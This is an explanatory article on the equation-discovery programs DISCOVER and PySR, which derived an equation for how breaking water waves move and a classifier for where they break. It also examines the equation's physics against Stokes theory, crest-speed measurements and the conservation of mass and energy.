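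A long enough formula can fit any data, including the errors in it, so these programs look for formulas that are both short and accurate. Even so, they can rarely test every possibility. The right-hand side of the breaking equation has seven quantities joined by six operators. With 13 quantities and three operators to choose from, there are about six trillion ways to write a formula of that length, although many are equivalent. The team's search covered 150,000 formulas, so the program had to learn which kinds were worth trying.

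### Writing an equation as a tree

*DISCOVER* (Du, Chen and Zhang, 2022) introduced the program that produced the breaking equation. The program searches for partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. It represents the right-hand side of each equation as a tree.

The non-breaking condition is a small example. Without its signs and coefficients, the right-hand side is uηx + w. The plus sign is at the top of the tree. Its left branch leads to a multiplication sign, which splits into u and ηx, and its right branch ends at w.

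Reading the tree from the top, and always finishing the left branch before starting the right, gives a sequence of five symbols:

+ × u ηx w

This sequence needs no brackets. Plus and times always take two entries and a quantity such as u takes none, so only one tree fits the sequence. The formula is complete once every operator has its two entries. A program can therefore build any formula by writing one symbol after another.

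### How DISCOVER searches

The symbols come from a recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. At each step, the network gives every available symbol a probability, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities. Suppose it has written + × u ηx and needs one more symbol. The last symbol, ηx, is on a different branch of the tree, so it is a poor guide to the next one. Du and colleagues instead give the network the two nearest neighbours in the tree, which here are the plus sign above the empty place and the multiplication sign beside it. The network can also use information from earlier symbols.

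From the start, sequences must follow certain rules, such as having fewer than 64 symbols and fewer than ten plus and minus signs. The program enforces these rules by lowering the probability of any symbol that would break them, often to zero.

The tree has no coefficients yet. To find them, the program splits the tree at the top plus sign into terms, here uηx and w, and calculates each term at every data point. It then looks for the coefficients that bring the sum of the terms closest to ηt. The table shows two points on the front face of the eight-second example wave. The first is the drop near the crest used earlier to illustrate the non-breaking condition, and the second is further down, where the surface is steeper.

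| Point | u (m/s) | ηx | uηx (m/s) | w (m/s) | ηt (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the crest | 2.0 | −0.10 | −0.200 | 1.05 | 1.250 |
| Further down | 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.225 | 1.65 | 1.875 |

The only multipliers that give the right ηt in both rows are −1 for uηx and 1 for w. No pair fits thousands of imperfect points exactly, so the program uses the pair with the smallest squared error. It then deletes any term whose multiplier is below 0.0001 in absolute value. This method is called sparse regression because it leaves only a few terms in the equation.

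Next, the program scores the formula:

R = (1 − 0.01n − 0.0001d) / (1 + E)

Here, n is the number of terms, d is the depth of the tree in levels, and E is the typical error in ηt (the root mean square). A formula with no error and no penalty would score 1. The tree for uηx + w has two terms and three levels, so with an error of 0.05 it scores 0.933. The penalty for a third term is about 0.01, so adding one raises the score only if it cuts the error below about 0.039.

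The penalty can also favour the wrong formula. Both rows of the table fit ηt = −12.5ηx perfectly, because the example wave keeps its shape and travels at 12.5 metres per second. This formula has one term and scores 0.99, while the non-breaking condition has two and scores 0.98. A search based on this wave alone would choose the shorter formula, which fails for any wave with a different speed. Only data from a variety of waves can rule out such formulas.

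The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, scores them and makes the successful ones more likely. By default, DISCOVER generates 500 formulas per round and keeps the best 2%, or ten. It then adjusts the network to make these ten more likely, with larger adjustments for higher scores. The other 490 have no influence, because the aim is to find one excellent formula rather than to raise the average quality. A small bonus for variety makes the network less likely to repeat the same symbols.

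For breaking waves, Tang and colleagues set the program to generate 150,000 formulas in 100 rounds of 1,500. If they kept the default 2%, the network learned from 30 formulas in each round.

Du and colleagues tested the method on equations they already knew. From clean data, it recovered the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, in about four minutes, with coefficients about 0.1% off on average. Noise made the search harder. With 1% noise, the program could not recover the Cahn–Hilliard equation, which describes how mixtures separate and contains fourth-order derivatives. The researchers sped up the search for that equation by adding a symbol for a combination of derivatives that they knew to be common in physics. With clean data, this reduced the number of rounds needed from 903 to 194.

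### Breeding formulas with PySR

The team also used PySR, a free program by Miles Cranmer that works more like animal breeding. It starts with a population of random formulas. It repeatedly draws a small group from the population, usually picks the best formula, and makes a copy with a random change. This change, called a mutation, might replace w with u, turning uηx + w into uηx + u.

PySR occasionally swaps parts of two formulas, which is called crossover. For example, it could swap u in uηx + w with g/ωp in (g/ωp)ηx, which would give (g/ωp)ηx + w and uηx.

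Each new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, even if a younger one is worse. According to Cranmer, this stops the population from specialising too early. The program occasionally simplifies all the formulas and tunes their constants. Many populations develop separately and exchange some of their members. At the end, PySR lists the best formula it found at each level of complexity, and the user can choose among them.

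PySR keeps its formulas from one round to the next and alters them, while DISCOVER keeps a network that has become more likely to produce good ones. Du and colleagues argue that random mutation and crossover waste time. In their tests, DISCOVER was faster than an older breeding program on four of five equations, but they did not include PySR in the comparison.

According to Tang's slides, PySR produced the early versions of the breaking equation. In the preprint, Tang and colleagues say that all the final results for that equation came from DISCOVER, which was more efficient for this problem. They used PySR for the breaking classifier, the formula that identifies where a wave is breaking, because DISCOVER was designed mainly for regression.

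Both programs arrived at the same two terms, which makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one search method. The confirmation is still weak, because the same researchers prepared the data and probably gave both programs much the same quantities.

### A trial with a known answer

Before searching for the breaking equation, Tang and colleagues checked whether DISCOVER could find the non-breaking condition. They simulated wave groups that did not break, using a potential-flow program, and collected over 20,000 data points. Each contained η, u and w with their first and second derivatives along the wave. DISCOVER returned:

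ηt = −1.043uηx + 0.978w

The program found the right two terms, with coefficients that differ from the true values of −1 and 1 by 4.3% and 2.2%. The preprint gives the error for w as less than 2%, which is slightly too low. For the drop near the crest in the table, the rediscovered formula gives a rise of 1.24 metres per second instead of 1.25. An earlier attempt in Tang's slides gave coefficients of −1.058 and 0.98.

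The trial shows that the whole procedure works. The team could calculate the derivatives accurately enough, and the program could pick two correct terms from a very large number of candidates. A mistake such as a reversed sign in the data would probably have shown up in the trial.

It was also much easier than the real task. The potential-flow program uses the non-breaking condition to move the surface, so an exact, short formula was certain to exist, and the team had given the algorithm every quantity in it. Nobody knows whether breaking waves follow any short formula. The breaking data are also rougher, since each value is a median of five runs and the surface can drop abruptly at the front of a jet.

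The larger difficulty is that a search returns its best formula whether or not that formula is right. Cranmer tested PySR on nine historical laws, with five attempts at each. It found seven of them every time, including Kepler's third law and Newton's law of gravitation. The other two were Planck's law, which describes the light from hot objects, and the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths that hydrogen emits. In all ten attempts at these, PySR returned only incorrect formulas. Cranmer could tell they were wrong because the correct ones were in textbooks. The correct formula for breaking waves isn't known beforehand, so researchers can only test a formula on waves that the search did not use.

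*Trondheim. Rediscovering shallow‑water soliton equations from video data* (Ehrnström, 2026) describes a harder trial with real water. The team filmed solitons, single humps of water that keep their shape as they travel, in a small flume. Two fundamentally different search methods recovered the same known equation from the videos, and the equation predicted the results of experiments that the team had held back. A comparable trial for DISCOVER would use videos of real non-breaking waves, with their measurement errors, instead of simulated waves, but the answer would still be an equation that physicists already had.

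### What people chose

The researchers made several decisions that limited which equations the program could find. Tang and colleagues describe their aim as finding a description of breaking "without any pre-assumed functional forms". That wording is fair as a contrast with eddy viscosity, because nobody wrote down the two terms in advance.

The researchers first decided what kind of equation to look for. They wanted a replacement for the non-breaking condition, so the left-hand side had to be ηt, and the right-hand side had to be a sum of terms calculated at the surface. One of Tang's slides from 2023 shows a more cautious plan to keep the non-breaking condition and search only for a correction to add to it. The final equation drops the non-breaking condition wherever a wave is breaking.

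They then gave the program 13 quantities to add, multiply and divide: the surface elevation η, the velocities u and w, the first and second derivatives of all three along the wave, the peak frequency in two forms (ωp and fp), g and π. The list has no third derivatives, so this search could not have found an equation like the one by Hao Xu and colleagues, which contains a third derivative. It also includes nothing about the water below the surface or how the wave was moving a moment earlier.

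The envelope B is not on the list either, although the second term of the breaking equation depends on it. The team calculates B as:

B = √(η² + ηH²)

Here, ηH is the surface elevation with each of its component waves shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The ingredients listed for the program include neither ηH nor a square root, so it could not have built B from them. It is unclear from the preprint how B entered the equation. The researchers may have given B to the program and left it off the list, in which case the program still selected it from many alternatives. Or they may have recognised the envelope in a less tidy result and substituted B themselves, which would make a central part of the equation a human contribution.

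Restricting the training points to the breaking region was just as important. Most of the water in the tank is not breaking at any moment, so a search over all of it would probably have returned the non-breaking condition again, or a compromise that fit neither kind of wave well. The restricted search did not cover how a wave passes from one rule to the other, so the researchers had to join the two rules themselves.

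According to the preprint's list of contributions, Tang, Adcock and Chen came up with the idea for the study, and Tang carried out the formal analysis. After the search had finished, people also worked out what the two terms mean physically. In an abstract for a talk, Tang describes doing this through mathematical derivation or simulation.

### Restoring the units

Every term in a physical equation must have the same units. The left-hand side of the breaking equation, ηt, is in metres per second, so each term on the right must be too. Tang and colleagues did not enforce this during the search, so DISCOVER could add a length to a speed if the sum fitted the data. Afterwards, the researchers made the units consistent by introducing characteristic quantities of each wave group, such as its peak frequency, and reran the sparse regression to get the final coefficients.

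The older version in Tang's slides, with its fixed number, shows the equation before this step:

ηt = −(g/ωp)ηx − 1.62Bηx

The first term already has the right units. In the second, B is a length and ηx has no units, so Bηx is in metres. The number 1.62 must therefore have units of "per second", like a frequency. In the preprint, the factor ωp/π takes its place.

A short calculation suggests how the two are related. Since ωp = 2π/Tp, the new factor is:

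ωp/π = 2/Tp

This equals 1.62 per second when Tp is about 1.23 seconds. The peak periods in the training data run from 1 to 2 seconds, so the new factor would give the old number for a wave group within that range. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers and does not come from Tang and colleagues.

The slides contain several versions of the number, which the next table converts in the same way. Some versions use U instead of B. U is probably another symbol for the envelope, because Tang says the equation with U contains only surface-elevation terms.

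| Number in the slides | Matching peak period | Within the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.25 s | Yes |
| 1.62 | 1.23 s | Yes |
| 1.64 | 1.22 s | Yes |
| 3.64 | 0.55 s | No |

The value 3.64 appears on slides about a simulation that was still in progress, and may be a misprint for 1.64. One version of the equation also has a plus sign before the second term, which would make higher waves travel more slowly. This is probably a mistake, since the other versions and the preprint have a minus sign.

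The match in the table is only a consistency check, because any number between 1 and 2 would correspond to some period in the training range. If the periods were spread evenly over that range, the average of 2/Tp would be about 1.39, somewhat lower than 1.6. The earlier dataset may have contained more short-period waves, or the steeper points may have had more influence on the fit.

For the eight-second example wave, ωp/π is 0.25 per second, so the old number would make the second term 6.5 times as large. The training data alone provide little information about such a long wave, so the change in the coefficient with wave size comes mainly from the requirement that the units match. If the coefficient depends only on g and ωp, it has to be a pure number times ωp, because no other combination has units of "per second". The regression then only has to find the pure number, which the team gives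 as 1/π, or about 0.318.

For the trial on non-breaking waves, the team published the fitted decimals, −1.043 and 0.978. For the breaking equation they published only the exact symbols, so readers cannot check how close the fitted value was to 1/π. The argument from units also relies on the assumption that surface tension and viscosity do not affect the coefficient. Both matter less in larger waves, so the assumption is safer for an ocean swell than for the waves in the virtual tank, where the team measured the coefficient.

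## What does the equation say?

The breaking equation gives the rate at which the modelled surface rises or falls at a fixed place during breaking:

ηt = −(g/ωp)ηx − (ωp/π)Bηx

Both terms contain the slope, ηx, so the equation is easier to read with the rest collected in brackets:

ηt = −(g/ωp + ωpB/π) ηx

This is the equation for a wave that keeps its shape, with the new expression in brackets in place of the phase speed. The surface therefore moves forward at the speed given by that expression. At the ends of a wave group the envelope B is close to zero, and the surface moves at g/ωp, the phase speed of a gentle wave at the peak frequency. In the middle of the group, where the waves are highest, the surface moves somewhat faster.

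In deep water the peak wavenumber kp equals ωp²/g, which gives another way to write the speed:

c = (g/ωp)(1 + kpB/π)

The product kpB is the local steepness. The percentage by which the wave speeds up depends only on this steepness, so it is the same for a small wave in a tank and an ocean wave of the same shape. The simulated groups have nominal steepnesses of 0.17 to 0.25, for which the wave speeds up by 5% to 8%.

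### A worked example

One of the wave groups that Tang and colleagues used in the flume at Imperial had a peak period of 1.2 seconds and a nominal amplitude of 83 millimetres. Taking that amplitude as the height of the envelope, the calculation runs as follows:

- The peak frequency ωp is 2π/1.2, or 5.24 radians per second.
- The first part of the speed, g/ωp, is 1.87 metres per second.
- The factor ωp/π is 1.67 per second. Multiplied by 0.083 metres, it gives 0.14 metres per second.
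- The total is 2.01 metres per second, which is about 7% more than the first part alone.

Where the front face drops by 30 centimetres per metre, the surface rises at 0.60 metres per second, compared with 0.56 without the second term. Over one period the crest advances 2.41 metres, about 17 centimetres further than it would without that term.

In a real calculation, B changes from place to place and from step to step. The quarter-cycle shift in its formula uses the whole surface profile, so a change in one part of the profile slightly alters the speed elsewhere.

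### Where the first term comes from

The first term follows from ordinary wave theory. A steep wave has sharp crests and flat troughs, and can be described mathematically as the sum of a main wave and smaller waves, called harmonics, whose wavelengths are a half, a third and smaller fractions of the main wave's. The table shows the first three parts of the eight-second example wave, with heights calculated from the standard deep-water formulas.

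| Part | Wavelength | Period | Height added at the crest | Speed as part of the wave | Speed as a separate wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main wave | 100 m | 8 s | 3 m | 12.5 m/s | 12.5 m/s |
| Second harmonic | 50 m | 4 s | 0.28 m | 12.5 m/s | 8.8 m/s |
| Third harmonic | 33 m | 2.7 s | 0.04 m | 12.5 m/s | 7.2 m/s |

The second harmonic travels at the same speed as the 100-metre wave because it is part of that wave's shape, whereas a separate 50-metre wave would fall behind. The harmonic has twice the main wave's wavenumber and twice its frequency, so its speed, which is frequency divided by wavenumber, is the same.

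In symbols, harmonic number n has the shape an cos(n(kpx − ωpt)), where an is its height. Its two rates of change are:

ηx = −n kp an sin(n(kpx − ωpt))

ηt = n ωp an sin(n(kpx − ωpt))

Dividing the second by the first gives −ωp/kp, whatever n is. The same relation therefore holds for the sum of all the harmonics:

ηt = −(ωp/kp) ηx

In deep water ωp² = gkp, so ωp/kp equals g/ωp, which is the first term. Tang and colleagues give essentially this derivation, although their intermediate lines leave out the quarter-cycle shift between a wave and its slope. The omission doesn't affect the result.

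Tang and colleagues describe the first term as a stand-in for w, the vertical velocity of the water in the non-breaking condition. In a gentle wave, the other part of that condition, −uηx, is negligible because it is the product of two small quantities. This leaves ηt ≈ w, so w must be close to −(g/ωp)ηx. This also explains why they found that the breaking equation gives reasonable results outside the breaking region.

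The derivation assumes a narrow band of frequencies, so that every free wave in the group has nearly the peak frequency, but real groups have a broader band. A component with a frequency 20% above the peak should travel at 83% of the peak component's speed, but the first term moves both at the same speed. After two peak periods, the higher-frequency component would be almost half a cycle ahead of where it should be.

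The wave group would also move too fast. In deep water, a group travels at half the speed of its crests, which appear at the back, pass through the group and die out at the front. Under the breaking equation, the crests and the group travel at almost the same speed, so in two periods the group advances about two wavelengths instead of one. These errors are tolerable only if the equation is applied to a small area for a short time.

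### Shallower water

Where the bottom slows the waves, the relation between frequency and wavenumber changes and the first term becomes:

−(g/ωp) tanh(kpd) ηx

Here d is the water depth. The function tanh is almost exactly 1 when the depth is more than half a wavelength, and it falls towards zero in very shallow water. In water 20 metres deep, the example wave would travel at 11.1 metres per second instead of 12.5.

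The flume at Imperial was 0.7 metres deep, about a third of a wavelength for the wave in the worked example, so the water was slightly too shallow to count as deep by the usual definition. Correcting for depth reduces the first term from 1.87 to 1.81 metres per second, which cancels nearly half of the 0.14 metres per second that the second term adds. Tang and colleagues give no finite-depth form for the second term and do not mention using the corrected first term for the flume.

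### How the second term differs from Stokes's theory

Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that steep waves travel faster than gentle ones. George Stokes worked out the effect in 1847 for a regular train of identical waves in deep water. Fedele, Banner and Barthelemy (2019), in *Crest speeds of unsteady surface water waves*, give the result as:

c = c₀ (1 + (kA)²/2 + (kA)⁴/8 + …)

Here c₀ is the speed of a very gentle wave, which equals g/ω in deep water. The increase is proportional to the square of the steepness, so halving the height of the wave cuts the increase to a quarter. In the breaking equation, the increase is proportional to the steepness, so halving the height halves the increase.

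Stokes's formula gives an increase of about 3% for the flume wave, which has a steepness of 0.23, compared with 7% from the breaking equation. The two formulas would agree at a steepness of 2/π, or 0.64, but regular waves can't exceed a steepness of about 0.45. The breaking equation therefore gives a higher speed for any wave that Stokes's theory covers.

Tang and colleagues note in the equation that it omits third-order terms, which shrink with the cube of the wave's height. Stokes's correction is one of these, because it multiplies the slope by the square of the steepness. The second term of the breaking equation is second-order, and a regular non-breaking wave has no change of speed at that order.

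### Do slow crests explain the difference?

Tang and colleagues suggest that the different dependence on height is probably due to the way a crest slows down before it breaks. This slowing is well established. Banner, Barthelemy and colleagues (2013), in *Linking reduced breaking crest speeds to unsteady nonlinear water wave group behavior*, simulated wave groups and tracked the tallest crest in each. In their main example, the crest slowed to 18% below the speed of a gentle wave at the peak frequency and stayed slow for about one period. In groups that broke, breaking began close to when the crest was slowest.

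Measurements agree with the simulations. Banner and colleagues averaged the speeds of spilling breakers over 240 cases in a wave basin and found that the breaking crests were slow. They also filmed the sea from a tower 16 kilometres off Venice and analysed 200 steep crests, most of them unbroken. At their steepest, these crests most commonly moved at about 75% of the gentle-wave speed.

The crest slows mainly because its shape changes. As a group of waves comes together, its tallest crest leans forward, becomes symmetrical near its greatest height and then leans back. While the crest straightens up, its highest point moves backwards relative to the rest of the wave. Fedele and colleagues showed that this happens even in very gentle waves. When the crest is highest, its speed is an average of the speeds of the component waves, weighted towards short waves because they contribute most to the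 crest's curvature. Short waves travel more slowly, so this weighting lowers the average. Steepness limits the slowing.

The breaking equation gives a definite crest speed, which can be compared with these results. Fedele and colleagues define the crest speed as −ηxt/ηxx, where ηxt is the rate at which the slope changes with time. Applying this definition to the breaking equation where the slope is zero gives exactly the speed in brackets. The next table lists the speeds for the flume wave.

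| Basis | Change from gentle-wave speed | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle wave | None | 1.87 m/s |
| Stokes's theory | +3% | 1.92 m/s |
| Breaking equation | +7% | 2.01 m/s |
| Typical crest as it starts to break | −20% | 1.50 m/s |

The suggestion therefore predicts the wrong sign for the second term. If slow crests had shaped this term, it should make waves travel more slowly than in Stokes's theory, but it makes them faster. A 20% reduction in speed would require a negative second term. Over one period, a crest that follows the equation would end up about 60 centimetres, or more than a quarter of a wavelength, ahead of one moving at the typical breaking speed.

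The equation could still be right about other parts of the wave. Banner and colleagues also tracked two points, one in front of the tallest crest and one behind it, where the surface crosses the still-water level. In their example of a wave that didn't break, the average speed of these points stayed between 1% below and 7% above the gentle-wave speed, even while the crest was slow. Earlier experiments found wave speeds from 17% below to 32% above the gentle-wave speed, according to *On the local properties of highly nonlinear unsteady gravity water waves* (2015). An increase of 7% is within both ranges.

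The correction is more likely proportional to B because water velocity is proportional to wave height. The second term replaces −uηx in the non-breaking condition and has the same form, with ωpB/π in place of the water velocity u. In simple theory, the water at a crest moves at ωpB, so ωpB/π is about a third of that speed.

In a regular wave, the effects of forward motion at the crests and backward motion in the troughs cancel, leaving only Stokes's smaller correction. The training data came only from the breaking region, which probably lies mostly on the front face and around the jet, where the water moves forwards and the effects would not cancel. The fit also gives most weight to points where the surface rises fastest, so it probably reflects the speed of the advancing front more than that of the crest. Tang and colleagues have not tested this explanation, but could do so by measuring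 the speeds of the front and the crest separately in their simulations.

### Does the equation conserve water?

A wave can move water around but cannot create or destroy it. In a tank with flat water at both ends, the area under the surface profile, measured from the still level, should therefore stay the same. Adding up the breaking equation over the whole tank shows how nearly it meets this requirement. After integration by parts, the rate at which the area changes is:

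(ωp/π) × the total of ηBx along the tank

Here Bx is the slope of the envelope. If all the waves have the same height, Bx is zero everywhere and the equation conserves water exactly. In a long group, Bx is small and hardly changes between a crest and the next trough. The surface is above the still level at the crest and below it in the trough, so the contributions of the crest and the trough almost cancel.

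The cancellation gets worse as the group becomes shorter. Suppose a group has the period and steepness of the flume wave and a bell-shaped envelope that drops to 61% of its maximum height one wavelength from the centre. Under the equation, the total amount of water would change each period by at most 0.007% of the water in one crest. If the envelope drops to 61% within half a wavelength, the figure rises to about 5%. A breaking wave with a nearly vertical front can have an even sharper envelope.

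In the breaking equation, speed depends on the envelope B, so two points at the same height η can move at different speeds. As a result, the water leaving one part of the tank may not exactly match the water entering the next. The two would match if speed depended on η instead, because each height would then have its own fixed speed.

To check that water was conserved, Tang and colleagues used the breaking equation alone, over the whole surface, for more than five peak periods. The calculation remained stable, and the total mass of water varied by less than 0.1%. Breaking typically lasts less than two periods, so the test covered more than enough time.

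However, the group in this test was not breaking. It had a smooth envelope, and the equation conserves water best for such groups. The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret. The net area between the profile and the still level is close to zero for a wave group, so the percentage probably refers to all the water in the tank. If the tank was as large as the one in the two-phase simulations, 66 metres long and 5 metres deep, 0.1% of its water would fill five or six crests of the flume wave.

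The full model adds another possible source of error because it uses the breaking equation on one part of the surface and the non-breaking condition on the rest. Where the two parts meet, the water leaving one may not equal the water entering the other. This error cannot appear in a run that uses a single equation everywhere.

### Where does the energy go?

Breaking removes much of a wave's energy, about 70% in the violent plunging breaker that Mostert and colleagues simulated. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its height, so losing 70% of it makes the wave about 45% lower if its length doesn't change. The breaking equation has no term for this energy loss.

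The slope is zero at the top of a crest. Both terms of the equation contain the slope, so the rate of change there is also zero, and the crest moves forward but cannot sink. The equation moves every other height on the profile forward unchanged too. The eddy-viscosity term, by contrast, lowers a crest directly.

Potential energy, which depends on how far the water is above or below the still level, stays nearly constant because, as with the mass, the front and back of a smooth envelope make opposite contributions. The equation contains no water velocities, so it does not track kinetic energy.

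DISCOVER could have included a damping term, because the researchers had given it ηxx. It may have left the term out because a crest sinks slowly compared with how fast the front face rises. In the earlier eddy-viscosity example, the crest fell 10 centimetres in about a second. A front face with a slope of 30 degrees, moving at two metres per second, rises more than ten times as fast. The search measured its error in ηt, so describing the front well could reduce that error much more than describing the sinking crest.

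Energy could still disappear at a shock. Tang and colleagues point out that the equation suppresses dispersion, so a steep front does not spread out into waves of different lengths. They compare this with shallow-water models that treat a breaking wave as a moving jump in the surface. In the breaking equation, the high middle of a group also slowly catches up to the lower waves ahead. If two heights reach the same place at once, the surface has to jump from one to the other, and some of the profile between them disappears along with its energy.

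A smooth group takes far too long to form a jump this way. With the flume wave and the wider bell-shaped envelope from the mass example, the first jump would form after more than 20 periods. In two periods, the highest part of the group gains only about 33 centimetres on the waves at the front edge. The steep front must therefore already exist when the breaking equation starts to apply, and the equation mainly preserves it. An envelope calculated from a nearly vertical front would be less smooth than this example, so the front could steepen faster.

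Even when a jump exists, the equation does not determine how much energy is lost. In the shallow-water models, conservation of mass and momentum fixes the speed of the jump, which determines the energy loss. The breaking equation has no exact conservation law to fix that speed. The loss would depend partly on how the computer program smooths the jump, so two programs that solve the same equation could give different answers.

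A potential-flow model could remove energy through its second surface condition, the one for pressure, but Tang and colleagues studied only the condition that moves the surface. Their combined model took the water velocities outside the breaking region from the two-phase simulations, which had already accounted for the lost energy. A program that calculated those velocities itself would need another way to remove that energy.

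### The crest and the fastest water

Tang and colleagues also argue from the equation that the highest point of a breaking wave and its fastest-moving surface water are in different places. They call this decoupling, or misalignment, and Tang presented it in the slides under the heading "New findings in fluid mechanics".

In a regular wave that is not breaking, the water moves forward fastest at the crest, where the surface is level, so the −uηx part of the non-breaking condition is zero there. If the fastest water is on the front face instead, a high speed coincides with a steep slope. Water moving at 1.5 metres per second where the surface drops by 40 centimetres per metre adds 0.6 metres per second to the rate at which the surface rises. The surface just ahead of the crest then rises quickly, which makes the front steeper still.

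Tang and colleagues compared two wave groups from the 2023 study that McAllister led. The highest point and the fastest water coincided in the group that nearly broke, but had separated in the one that was about to overturn, where −uηx was also much larger around the crest. The team found the same separation throughout breaking in one of their own two-phase simulations. They noted that it superficially resembles a mismatch in acceleration that N. E. Pizzo reported in a 2017 study of surfing.

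These comparisons are better evidence than the form of the equation. The team took the absence of u and w from the breaking equation as a sign that the surface and the water no longer move together. But the equation for a regular wave, ηt = −(g/ω)ηx, contains no water velocities either, and in that wave the fastest water is exactly at the crest. An equation can leave out the velocities because the slope already provides enough information.

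The team's claim that the separation happens only in breaking waves is also doubtful. In the simplest wave theory, a crest's highest point and its fastest water move slightly apart whenever the crest's components do not all peak together. For example, if two components differ in frequency by 20%, and the shorter one is half as high and an eighth of a cycle out of step, the two points are about 0.4% of a wavelength apart, or nine millimetres for a wave the size of the one in the flume. Breaking may greatly increase a separation that already exists in any leaning crest. The team published plots of the separation but no typical distance, so it is hard to tell where the increase begins.

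The choice of a single-valued surface cannot explain the whole effect. The group about to overturn still had only one height at each position, so the separation there did not depend on ray casting. The separation also makes physical sense, since a crest about to throw water forward should have fast water on its front side.

After the crest folds over, the result depends more on how the team defined the surface. Ray casting misses any faster water on the underside of the jet. When the jet lands and splashes, the highest recorded point can jump from the old crest to the splash, although no water has travelled between them. Taking the median can also pair a height from one run with a velocity from another. Tang and colleagues therefore call the separation robust only "within the proposed effective air-water boundary".

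"Decoupling" therefore describes the relation between the water and the simplified surface, not the real surface. Experimenters could use a tank to measure the distance between the crest and the fastest water. The cameras at Imperial recorded the shape of the surface but not the velocity of the water, so that experiment could not confirm the separation.

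## How does the model decide where a wave is breaking?

The breaking equation replaces the non-breaking condition only in the breaking region, so a program that uses both has to find this region at every step. Tang and colleagues first marked the region in their finished simulations. They then used PySR to search for a formula, the breaking classifier, that could identify it from the surface and the water velocities at a single moment.

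### Labelling the simulated waves

At each recorded position and time, the team compared two values of ηt. One was the rate at which the simulated surface actually rose or fell. The other was the rate that the non-breaking condition gave for the water velocities at that point. They labelled the point as breaking if the two differed by more than 5% of the largest ηt:

|−uηx + w − ηt| > 0.05 × largest |ηt|

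If the fastest-rising part of the surface rises at 1.5 metres per second, the allowance is 7.5 centimetres per second everywhere. A point on the front face then counts as breaking if the condition gives 0.60 metres per second and the surface rises at 0.90, because the difference is 30 centimetres per second. If the condition gives 2 centimetres per second at a point in calm water and the surface rises at 6, the condition is wrong by a factor of three, but the point does not count as breaking because the difference is only 4 centimetres per second.

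The team chose 5% to allow for noise from calculating the rates of change numerically. In waves that did not break, the two sides differed by less than 1%. The team did not say whether the largest ηt came from one moment or from the whole run. This could matter because the recorded height jumps as the tip of a jet passes, and one very large ηt raises the allowance at every other point.

The label marks places where the equation for the non-breaking condition fails, not a visible feature such as foam. That condition holds however steep the wave is, as long as the surface has one height at each position. The labelled region should therefore first appear at about the time the crest folds over, after breaking has become inevitable.

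A forecast cannot use this test, because it requires the true ηt, the very quantity that the model is supposed to predict.

### The formula that PySR found

PySR normally fits numbers, so the team changed its scoring to make it sort points into two classes. In the usual form of this method, breaking points are labelled 1 and all others −1. The program multiplies each point's label by the candidate formula's value to get a measure of agreement, a. The penalty is (1 − a)² if a is below 1 and zero otherwise. For a breaking point, a formula value of 1.5 has no penalty, 0.3 has a penalty of 0.49, and −0.3 has a penalty of 1.69.

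The search used 1,000 populations of 33 formulas each. A formula could have a complexity of up to 20, which by default means 20 symbols, and could use only addition, multiplication and division. The result was short:

ηx ux / fp > 2.5

Here ux is how much the forward speed of the surface water, u, changes per metre along the wave. On the front face of a crest, the surface slopes down and the water ahead moves more slowly than the water behind, so ηx and ux are both negative and their product is positive. Both ux and fp are measured "per second", so the left-hand side has no units and the same threshold can apply to small and large waves.

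In the eight-second example wave, which does not break, the left-hand side never exceeds about 0.22. A wave with the same period breaks only where the product of ηx and ux exceeds 0.31 per second. Where the front face drops by 60 centimetres per metre, the water's forward speed would have to fall by at least 52 centimetres per second over each metre.

The non-breaking condition suggests why this product is a useful signal. Differentiating the condition along the wave and moving one term to the left gives:

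ηxt + uηxx = −uxηx + wx

The left-hand side is the rate at which the slope changes for someone drifting forward with the water. The first term on the right is the part of that change caused by fast water catching up with slow water. Dividing this term by fp gives the change per peak period. The classifier marks places where this bunching alone would increase the front's slope by more than 2.5 in one peak period if it continued at the same rate, for example from 0.6 to above 3.1. This interpretation is not in the preprint.

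The formula may miss a strip at the top of a breaking crest. If the water moves fastest at a point on the front face, its speed increases from the crest to that point while the surface slopes down. ux and ηx then have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the formula does not mark the strip as breaking.

Tang and colleagues plotted the predicted region beside the labelled one for a simulated wave that PySR had not used. They reported that the two regions had a similar pattern in space and time, and that agreement was consistent across their test data. They did not give the percentage of points classified correctly.

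### Converting the threshold to a slope

With the simplest wave theory, the classifier becomes a test of slope alone. In a gentle regular wave in deep water, the forward speed of the water at the surface is proportional to the surface elevation:

u = ωpη

Taking the gradient of both sides, and using ωp = 2πfp, gives:

ux = 2πfpηx

Substituting this into the classifier cancels fp:

2πηx² > 2.5

ηx² > 0.398

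|ηx| > 0.63

A slope of 0.63 is an angle of about 32 degrees. This is close to a result by Stokes, who argued in the nineteenth century that the steepest possible regular wave in deep water has a pointed crest with an angle of 120 degrees. Each side of the crest falls away at 30 degrees, a slope of 0.58. A wave of this shape is about a seventh as high as it is long, so a wave 100 metres long would be about 14 metres high. At its crest, the water moves as fast as the wave.

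Tang and colleagues attributed the gap between 0.63 and 0.58 mainly to linear theory. The theory assumes gentle slopes and places the fastest water at the crest, but the team found that the fastest water is not at the crest in breaking waves. The labels may also contribute, since they mark waves that have already started to fold. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because Stokes's slope corresponds to a threshold of 2.09 under the same approximation, not 2.5.

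The match with Stokes's wave is encouraging, but no single slope marks the start of breaking in all conditions. According to the review in *Fold catastrophe in breaking waves*, simulations without surface tension support the 30-degree limit, while with surface tension the critical angle can approach 60 degrees. The paper's own theory puts the point of no return at 22.5 degrees, a slope of 0.41, and the paper leaves open whether a universal slope threshold exists.

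*On the limiting geometry of unsteady breaking waves subject to co-flowing wind* (Cao, 2026) compares measures of steepness using three sets of tank experiments. The steepness of the crest front was at least about 0.2 whenever breaking began, but above this minimum it decreased as the wind grew stronger. Cao concluded that wind and interactions between waves help trigger breaking in ways that the wave's shape cannot explain. Crest-front steepness is a different measure from local slope, so the 0.2 does not contradict the 0.58 or the 0.63.

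### Comparing the water with the crest

The best-supported criterion for the start of breaking is the ratio of the water's forward speed at a crest to the speed of the crest itself. *On a unified breaking onset threshold for gravity waves* (Barthelemy, Banner and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which no crest broke if its ratio stayed below 0.85, and every crest broke once its ratio exceeded 0.86.

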